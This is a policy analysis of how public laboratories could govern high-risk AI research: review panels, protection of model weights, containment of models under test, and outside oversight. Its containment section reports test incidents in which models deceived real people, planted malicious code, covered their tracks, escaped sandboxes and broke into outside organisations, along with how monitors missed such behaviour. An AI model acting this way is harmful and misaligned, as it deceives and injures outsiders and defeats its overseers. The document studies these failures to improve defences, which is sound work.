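The panel may not understand what it is approving. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a well-written safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because people work under time pressure and AI can write convincing documents. The paper proposes that decision-makers state what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument and predict what follows from it. The method produced useful analysis in two trial scenarios, but its tests have not yet been tried on real decision-makers.

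Before each high-tier project, a laboratory could have panel members write down what they expected the model to be able to do, then compare their predictions with the results. If they were often wrong, the laboratory would need other experts or more cautious limits. Few people have the right experience, and many of them work for AI companies, so it would be better for several laboratories to share one national panel.

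Vague rules are also a problem. ASPR's page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the government's 2026 biology policy as "a single, clear standard". But *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter controls, who thinks officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Another expert, Gigi Gronvall, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

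The 2024 policy's list of pathogens made Category 1 more predictable, but a list can't include a danger nobody has thought of. The 2026 policy covers any pathogen, but scientists struggle to tell what work it excludes. An AI laboratory could combine the two approaches by asking factual questions, such as whether the safeguards are off, and one general question about other serious dangers. Researchers could ask for a ruling before they write a full proposal, and the laboratory could publish short summaries of past decisions without hazardous details.

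Reviewers may favour their own laboratory, especially if it has reserved hours that it wants to use. Both biology policies have rules against conflicts of interest, but under the 2026 policy each university still appoints the committee that first reviews its own scientists. For AI, the laboratory's staff could decide low-tier cases, and another body could appoint the panel. Reviewers could also be too cautious, since people will blame them for an accident but probably not for a discovery that never happened. A right of appeal would help, and the 2024 biology policy required universities to let scientists appeal against decisions on how to classify their work.

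The hardest problem is that researchers can take a refused project elsewhere. An AI researcher can download a model and rent GPUs, without the laboratory, trained staff and pathogen that a biologist needs. Even the worst-case biology study would need only about $1 million of computing, so a wealthy donor could fund the same experiment with no review and much weaker security.

For this reason, the panel should usually suggest a safer design before it refuses. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society ASM made a similar argument about the 2026 biology policy. He said the United States should invest in facilities and training to do such research safely instead of risking a ban, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A secure computer and expert help would give AI researchers a good reason to accept some conditions.

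Some projects should still be refused. Applicants should have to disclose earlier refusals, and public laboratories should share their decisions, so that a team refused by Oak Ridge can't simply go to Argonne. These rules would not bind private companies or foreign laboratories. Only legislation could cover private work within the country, and the US government has not yet managed that even for pathogen research.

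## How would models, data and results be protected from theft?

A public laboratory could protect most high-risk AI research with a secure enclave, a computing environment that is isolated from other users and networks and has controls on what enters and leaves. A few projects need much stronger protection and may require a machine with no outside connection. Such machines are expensive and exclude many researchers, so the right level of security depends on what a thief would gain.

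### What thieves might want

The most valuable target is usually a company's unreleased model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can use it without safeguards or monitoring.

The laboratory may also hold altered weights that are worth less money but could do more harm. Other sensitive material may include hazardous data, such as laboratory protocols that experts wrote to train a model, as well as private test questions and records of prompts that produce dangerous answers.

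Measures that stop people from copying huge files don't prevent the theft of test questions or research ideas. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, but 600 test questions fit in an email, and a researcher can remember the main idea behind a new training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some research insights.

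Criminals might sell or publish what they steal, and a foreign state might use it to catch up with American companies. An insider already has a login, and another user of the same machine might need only a mistake in the file permissions to gain access. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

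### Why open supercomputers are a poor fit

Open-science supercomputers serve many users, often thousands, who log in remotely and move large amounts of data. *High-Performance Computing Security*, a NIST guide by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), explains the resulting weaknesses.

A thief who takes over a student's account can often see, from the login computer, the commands that other users type and the jobs they submit. If the thief finds a software flaw that gives administrator rights on one compute node, those rights may extend to every node. A hostile computer attached to the shared file system controls all the files on it. The thief could then copy a model's weights out through the fast links that scientists use for their data. At 100 gigabits a second, copying 2,000 gigabytes would take less than three minutes.

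Data can leak without a break-in. A finished job can leave data in a GPU's memory, where the next user may find it. Nodes also read each other's memory directly for speed, which can bypass the operating system's protections. Users bring in a lot of outside software, and one data-mining package depends on 150 other pieces of code. Guo and colleagues add that scientists may value security only if it doesn't noticeably slow their work.

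### The main defences

An enclave gives a project its own accounts, login point and compute nodes. Researchers reach Rio, a University of Virginia system with high-security storage, through a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the university runs). A basic virtual machine is free, according to University of Virginia Research Computing's *Rio HPC Expansion* (2026). This arrangement can keep all the files inside the enclave, so that a stolen laptop contains none of them.

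If other projects use the same nodes, staff need to clean them between jobs by resetting the GPUs and restarting the nodes. A ten-minute clean takes up about a third of one percent of the machine's time if it follows a 48-hour job, but half if it follows a ten-minute job.

An enclave should also have separate storage. On most supercomputers the nodes, rather than the disks, control who can open a file, so an attacker who controls a node may be able to read everything. If only the enclave's nodes can attach to its disks, someone who breaks in elsewhere on the machine won't be able to reach the weights. Staff have to protect backups to the same standard, because a thief will look for the least secure copy.

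Encryption makes stolen files useless without the key. Encrypting a whole file system protects the data if disks are stolen, but does not stop users from reading each other's files. Giving each user or group a separate key can prevent this, and can even keep administrators out. A model's weights must still be decrypted while a GPU uses them. "Confidential computing" reduces this exposure by decrypting them only inside protected hardware.

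The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier AI, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's ordinary processor for part of this protection and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

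A laboratory can also limit how fast data leave. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the speed of the connection out of any enclave that holds the most sensitive weights. At one megabit a second, which is enough for text, stealing a trillion-weight model would take 185 days, and a 70-billion-weight model 13 days.

Limiting the speed of outgoing data works less well when the original model is public, because a thief needs only the changes. If a team trained extra weights equal to 1 percent of the 70-billion-weight model, a thief could copy them out in about three hours. Staff would therefore also have to inspect outgoing files. Some of RAND's experts thought speed limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

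A two-person rule prevents an insider from copying the weights or changing the security settings alone. The draft standard requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. The rule fails if both people collude, so the laboratory should not let a researcher choose the second person.

An air gap removes every connection to outside networks. Staff carry files in and out on physical media, and researchers have to work at approved sites. This stops ordinary online theft, but RAND's list of attacks still includes attacks on air-gapped networks. Insiders and corrupted software updates remain a danger, and computers also give off signals that can reveal what they are doing. Berkeley Lab's *HPC and Scientific Networking Security* describes a project that identifies a computer's activity from its power use. The most secure sites shield their rooms and condition their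 power supply to guard against such leaks.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report groups these and other measures into five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the level below. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and access logs |
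| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders and industrial spies | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
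| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND describes the lists of measures as benchmarks, not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

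*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is not enough to stop foreign states. It also describes how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. A laboratory that admits outside partners faces the same risk, although using a model is not the same as having its weights.

The companies' own statements broadly match that rating. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic says it is well protected against organised criminals and corporate spies. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but *AI companies aren't planning to secure* criticises the company for giving no details and no way to hold it to account.

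*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that security level 3 (SL3) suits current models, even though real assurance would need SL5. One reason it gives is that a careful company that was alone in adopting SL5 would still face pressure from less careful rivals. This reason is weaker for a public laboratory, which has no product to release.

Public supercomputers do not appear to have published ratings. An ordinary account on an open machine such as Frontier is probably no better than SL2, since users share storage and can copy files out freely. DOE is working on security for its newer AI platform, part of the Genesis Mission. The mission was due to produce a plan for protecting its datasets by the end of March 2026, and its teams simulate AI attacks to test their defences, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission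 platform this year*.

SL5 may now be closer to achievable. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft standard, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 experts for years with up to $1 billion. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says proven technology is already enough to build SL5 centres for running finished models. These centres would use one-way data links and fixed software, so they would suit a planned capability test but not a team that wants to retrain a model or change its code every day.

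### The federal standard and classified networks

Many universities already follow a different standard, NIST SP 800-171, to protect sensitive unclassified information. RAND includes it as one of many measures for SL3, so a system that meets the standard might still fall short of SL3 because it lacks software that prevents copying, a programme to detect disloyal staff, or tests in which skilled people try to break in.

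A shared university machine can meet the standard. In June 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that its Triton cluster could hold controlled health data under SP 800-171. Bruch (2026) reports in *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* that this took a rigorous review of security and data handling across the whole cluster. Researchers also need their university to attest that the system complies. They can then pay for time as they use it or buy their own nodes.

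NIST has separate guidance for supercomputers. In the draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) adapted 60 security controls so they would not slow the machines too much. They started from NIST's "moderate" set of controls and noted that a machine shared by separate groups might need further rules. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. A laboratory could use this guidance to build an enclave, but should not expect it to stop a determined foreign state.

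Classified networks are much stricter, requiring cleared users, guarded buildings and approved encryption. But a classified network does not automatically reach SL5, which calls for protection equivalent to what some of the government's most sensitive secrets receive. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have had severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

A public laboratory has one advantage over a company, which is that it can use government clearances to vet staff. The draft SL5 standard relies on private vetting and acknowledges that this may not be enough. However, a laboratory that required clearances would lose most of its foreign researchers.

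### How Venado became a classified machine

The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos is an example of what researchers can lose in such a move. When the laboratory unveiled Venado in April 2024, a manager called it "an institutional resource" that staff across the laboratory could use, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Unveils Venado Supercomputer*. In its first year, researchers used it to study new materials, DNA and disease, and the power grid. Its 2,560 Nvidia chips with GPUs could supply about 22 million GPU-hours a year, nearly half as many as Isambard-AI.

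In July 2024 staff told Nextgov/FCW that they would eventually move "a portion" of Venado to classified work. They had no date for this and did not plan to run OpenAI's models on it. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network and run OpenAI's models there.

Venado's move was under way by May. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), an associate director said that the plan had always been to move Venado but that it "happened quickly" because of the pace of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier plan to move only part of the machine.

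*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press report that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought model weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, apparently in May 2025. By August 28, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) lists plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among the new research subjects, so some of the work may well count as high-risk AI research. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI's models for national security research* reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access. That is probably too high, because OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership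 with the U.S. National Laboratories* gives 15,000 as the number of scientists at all the national laboratories.

OpenAI worked with Microsoft to install the model. It also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. On a classified network, the company presumably cannot monitor conversations as it does for ordinary customers, so these reviews are probably the main way it can influence how the laboratories use the model.

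There appears to be no public count of the researchers who lost access. They probably included students, foreign nationals and outside partners without clearances, along with any staff whose projects had to stay unclassified. Some could move to other machines, such as Chicoma, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Connecting LANL HPC Platforms* lists on an unclassified Los Alamos network.

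In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to install another AI machine for basic science in 2026. It later said that it expected Vision, a new system for unclassified work, to be running in 2027. If Vision is the replacement, the gap will last about two years, during which Venado could have given unclassified projects 45 million GPU-hours. Those hours were still used, since the laboratories have reported increased use of the models on Venado. But Los Alamos could have avoided the gap for users doing unclassified work by waiting for the replacement or by moving only part of the machine.

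### What each step costs

Prices for this kind of security are hard to find. The best official guide is a pilot programme in the U.S. Code's *Advanced computing*, in which Congress authorised $38 million over three years for secure enclaves at three universities, or almost $13 million each. Later enclaves could be cheaper, because the law also provides for a standard design and templates that others can copy.

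The other figures below are rough illustrations. They assume a member of staff costs $200,000 a year, fast storage costs $500 a terabyte, and the enclave uses 5 percent of Isambard-AI. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time staff.

| Measure | Money | Delay | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | About $13 million over three years | Months to set up, then some paperwork for each team | People who fail the checks |
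| Separate storage | $0.5 million for a petabyte | Little | Nobody |
| Encryption | $240,000 a year if it slows computing by 5 percent | Little, unless the laboratory needs new chips | Nobody |
| Checks on outgoing data | $400,000 a year for two reviewers | Perhaps two days for each batch of results | Teams that need quick results |
| Two-person rule | $2 million a year | Waiting for the second person | Few people |
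| Air gap | Up to $155 million to $275 million for a complete new centre | Years to build, and slow software updates afterwards | Anyone who cannot work on site |

The air-gap figure is the Federation of American Scientists' estimate for an expanded CAISI, which would include much more than an air gap. Disconnecting an existing machine would cost far less, but researchers could lose access to it, as Venado's former users did.

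The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which they can do only if their buildings and hardware are already prepared. A laboratory that expects to hold very dangerous models in 2029 should therefore plan the building now, even if it starts with a modest enclave.

### Which projects need the most protection?

RAND sees no value in guarding copies of public weights, and small model organisms need only ordinary good security. A team that tests a public model without its safeguards should still protect its prompts and the model's answers.

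Worst-case fine-tuning for biology starts from a public model, so a foreign state that could spend $1 billion on a theft could instead download the same model and repeat the training for about $1 million. SL5 would therefore add little protection against that state, unless the training used secret or very rare data. Terrorists and criminals are more likely to lack the skills to repeat the work, and SL3 is meant to stop them. A laboratory should aim for at least SL3 on these projects and delete the fine-tuned weights promptly.

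Tests that use nuclear weapons secrets belong on a classified network. Private test questions on other subjects can usually stay in an enclave where very few people can read them.

An unreleased frontier model needs at least as much security at the laboratory as at the company that made it, because a thief can attack whichever copy is easier to steal. If the laboratory has to hold the weights instead of studying the model on the company's machines, SL4 would be a sensible minimum, since a state has much more to gain from stealing a model it cannot download.

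The case for SL5 is strongest for research that could automate most of AI development. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company approaching that point as a primary use case for their standard. A written description of a better training method could be as valuable as the weights, so the laboratory would have to control notes, conversations and screens just as carefully, and limit how many people know the whole method.

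## How would a laboratory keep models under test from acting outside?

A model under test can attack outside computers or people even if the laboratory has protected it from theft. In July 2026, AISI found that models it was testing had spent three days taking unauthorised actions on the internet, some against real people. Companies and their contractors had similar incidents around the same time. A laboratory could make computing time conditional on better containment, though some conditions would make its tests less realistic.

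The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an AI agent. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the model's commands run inside the sandbox, which limits what they can reach. Testers may still leave openings in the sandbox, on purpose or by mistake.

### The AISI incident

AISI wanted to compare a new "cyber range" with one it already used. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to find and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the models open internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to bring out the models' full abilities. AISI says both choices were common practice in such tests.

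Models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in five Mythos 5 runs included unauthorised actions. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

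That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer and sent deceptive messages to real people. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and material that it left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). Runs that should have been independent therefore affected each other, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

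The activity began on Saturday, July 25. On the morning of Tuesday, July 28, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI has found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them.

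AISI contacted GitHub before announcing the incident on August 4. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users involved. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on August 3, six days after the discovery.

### What went wrong

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The sandbox protected AISI, but the open internet connection left others exposed. Staff had judged this risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and AISI says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

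The instructions were also faulty. In a number of runs, they misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This is only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the models could use the internet.

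*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a paper from AISI (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated, and that it often kept attacking in situations where, if asked separately, it said a real person would be harmed. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and Mythos 5 tried to in 60 percent of runs. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never did, but they were also more likely to suspect a test, so they may not be better behaved in real use.

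### What AISI changed

In August AISI promised that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It also promised live monitoring that could flag or block a model's actions, and better test design. Staff would check that each task could be solved by the intended route, and would assume that a capable model might try to exceed its instructions.

AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking tests. About two months later, on October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. AISI described the work as a first phase.

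AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour that it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for an independent review. The two were still settling the review's scope in August. By the time of the investigation paper, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, which does not appear to have published any findings yet.

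### Incidents at company and contractor sites

On July 21, a week before AISI's discovery, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's later account shows that staff missed warning signs and had gaps in their monitoring, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Sources in a news story carried by iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) said that OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week.

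The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents involved test environments built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

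Three Anthropic models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised that the targets were real and carried on, Mythos 5 concluded despite the signs that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents, all in tests built by the contractor Irregular. Irregular also told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

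| Test site | Operator | How models reached outsiders | Time before the operator or developer noticed | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government | Internet access open on purpose | About three days | No known harm |
| OpenAI | Company | Unknown software flaw | About a week, according to press sources | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Irregular, with Anthropic's models | Contractor | Internet access open by mistake | Up to three months | Break-ins at three organisations, by the first count |
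| Irregular, with OpenAI's models | Contractor | Internet access open by mistake | Unclear | Break-in at one website |

Public ownership neither caused nor prevented the problem. AISI noticed sooner than the others and did less damage, but it had deliberately left the connection open, and a cautious stranger refused the code. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google. All these organisations had weak containment or slow monitoring, and all were running hacking tests, which reward a model for persistence and for finding ways around obstacles. A national laboratory that ran such tests in the same way should expect similar results.

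### Internet access only when a project needs it

A laboratory can attach containment conditions to the computing hours it allocates and stop the jobs of a team that ignores them. These conditions matter mainly for projects in which a model can run commands, because a model that only answers questions has no direct way to attack anyone. Most projects that let a model run commands would need more than the quickest tier of approval.

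The simplest condition is that tests run without an internet connection unless the team justifies one. In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to adopt this as the default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows one outside connection, to the model itself, and asks testers to verify the setup before every evaluation. A public laboratory testing an open-weight model could go further and allow no outside connection, because the model would run on the laboratory's own machine.

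Cutting off internet access probably reduces realism more than any other condition. Real attackers download tools and look up known software flaws, so a sealed model may score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. The laboratory could then wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Teams can recover much of the realism by copying common tools and manuals into the sandbox, but they won't think of everything the model could use.

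A team could therefore run the sealed test first and request internet access only if the result left an important question open. Even then, the laboratory could let the model download files from named sites but prevent it from creating accounts, posting material or sending messages. Such a filter would have blocked most of what AISI's agents did, but it would need testing because a model might find a way around it.

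### Live monitoring that can stop a run

AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but the alert came three days after the activity began. Anthropic has since built a program that monitors its internal hacking tests as they run. When the program detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A laboratory could refuse to start a job without a similar program.

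The monitor should check the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5's reasoning made the attack look legitimate, so one of the company's monitors, which reviewed transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the behaviour.

False alarms make tests less realistic by cutting runs short. In a hacking test, much of the permitted behaviour looks suspicious. If a monitor wrongly flagged one action in 1,000, a run of 200 actions would have an 18 percent chance of being stopped by mistake. The model's score would then understate its ability. Pausing the run while a person decides would reduce this problem, but keeping one person on duty around the clock would cost about $1 million a year. A cheaper option is to run the riskiest tests only during working hours, which would rule out some long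 tasks.

### Limits set before the run

Before a run starts, the team should write down which systems the model may attack, what it may do there, and what will end the test. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to access the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access, which may turn out to be false. It also asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable, and to have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. AISI's experience suggests that agents in separate runs should also have no way to leave each other messages or passwords.

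Instructions alone are not enough. AISI's investigators replayed the July incident in a simulation and added an instruction not to attack to Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. When it did not complete an attack in the 100 new scenarios, the main reason it gave was usually a practical obstacle rather than the harm an attack would cause. A laboratory should therefore rely mainly on technical barriers.

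A team should also repeat its checks whenever it changes models. When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Clear limits make a capability test only slightly less realistic, because the model can still use every method it knows inside the range. But they would spoil a test of whether a model respects unstated boundaries. Researchers can run that test in a full simulation, as AISI did for its investigation, but the model may recognize that it is in one. In AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

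### Notifying people and reporting incidents

If a model reaches outsiders, the team should have to tell the laboratory within 24 hours, the same limit the 2026 US biology policy sets. It should also warn the affected people or organisations as soon as it can identify them, because someone whose passwords a model has stolen needs to change them quickly. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and notified the affected organisations on July 27, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account.

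Notification happens after the run, so it barely reduces the test's realism, but the team must record everything the model contacts. The laboratory should also find out in advance whom to call at the company that supplied the model.

The team should then write an incident report with a timeline, the causes, the known effects and the changes it will make. The report should also cover a search of the team's earlier runs, since Anthropic found its first three incidents only by looking back. Reporting can make the test slightly less realistic for later models, which might recognise it if a detailed account ended up in their training data. To limit this, the team can keep the exact scenario in a restricted version. In their investigations, AISI and Anthropic similarly let a few researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies.

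Teams will report problems more readily if they don't lose computing time by doing so. A two-month pause like AISI's could make a project lose hours under rules such as Argonne's. As with safety reviews, the laboratory should pause the project's deadlines while it investigates, unless the team broke the agreed limits or hid the incident.

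## Who would oversee the laboratory, and what would be published?

Even if a panel approves every dangerous project at a laboratory, it may not know what happens afterwards, so someone outside the laboratory has to check that the right projects reached the panel and that staff enforced its conditions and reported incidents. American and British auditors and legislators can already investigate public laboratories, but they mostly recommend changes rather than order them, and classification limits what they can tell the public. AI companies have recently let outside assessors work in their offices, and a public laboratory could do the same.

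### Who can inspect a public laboratory?

DOE's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and mismanagement from inside the department. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives this official access to the department's records and the power to subpoena documents from others, including the contractors that run the laboratories. The inspector general cannot order a laboratory to change anything. The president can remove inspectors general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 of them without giving the required notice and reasons. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

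The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, usually because a law or a committee asks it to. In August 2026, for example, House Democrats asked GAO what the government's cybersecurity agency could no longer do after losing about a third of its staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). Legislators could also ask GAO whether a laboratory had enough people to supervise its high-risk projects. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, with exceptions such as records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

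Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, and Congress controls the budget. The House Science Committee's leaders argue in *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation* that their authority extends to any organisation that receives federal money. They also reject general claims of confidentiality and want a reason for each document withheld. On that view, a university that runs a laboratory for DOE could not refuse a request just because the work was sensitive.

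The minority party usually can't issue subpoenas, so this kind of oversight depends on elections. Democrats won both houses in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel because they want to protect their own jurisdiction. DOE's civilian laboratories, its weapons laboratories and CAISI already answer to different committees, so a programme that used all three could easily have no committee that saw all of it.

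In the UK, a select committee of Parliament can call for witnesses and papers, but it cannot force ministers to attend and has almost no practical way to punish a refusal. Civil servants, including AISI's staff, give evidence on behalf of ministers. The National Audit Office has stronger rights to see documents, under the National Audit Act 1983. It examines whether departments spend money well but cannot question the merits of their policy, so it could ask whether AISI wasted its computing time, but not whether the government should train dangerous models.

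| Overseer | What it can obtain | Main limit on its power | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE inspector general | Department records, and others' documents by subpoena | Can only recommend changes | Staff need clearances, and public reports omit secrets |
| GAO | Agency records, if necessary through a court | Can only recommend changes | Cannot sue for some intelligence records |
| Congressional committees | Documents and witnesses | Usually need the majority's support | Staff need clearances, and hearings may be closed |
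| Parliament's select committees | Papers and witnesses | Cannot compel ministers | Ministers can withhold sensitive material |
| National Audit Office | Documents it needs for its audits | Cannot question policy | Public reports omit secrets |

### AISI's weak legal position

AISI is part of a government department and was not created by an Act of Parliament, so ministers can close it or change its job without a vote. In February 2025 they renamed it and moved its focus towards security. AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or stop a release.

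AISI has nevertheless been fairly influential. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on several of their 2026 models list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. Developers cooperate partly because AISI's testers are good, and they could continue to cooperate without a law requiring it. But a developer that expected a damaging result could decline the test.

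A law that gave AISI power over developers would not make AISI itself more accountable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that overseers can see what an institution does, make it justify itself to a competent body, and impose consequences. After its models acted outside their test in July 2026, AISI published an incident report and asked METR for an independent review, which partly met the first two conditions. However, AISI published the report voluntarily and chose the reviewer itself. Any consequences would have come mainly from ministers, who had their own reasons to avoid embarrassment. Parliament could fix this by requiring incident reports and giving a named outside body the right to inspect AISI.

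Overseers who can only ask questions may be unable to get findings published. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that questions from Congress had not changed that by November.

### The framework is still secret

CBS News reported that the White House's August framework for testing models does not require the government or the companies to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive.

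The framework's text was still not public by early November, despite a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

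On October 30 the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official list. The AI framework is seven pages long and dates from July 31. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The earliest dates from June 25, so officials were apparently approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law, business confidentiality and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

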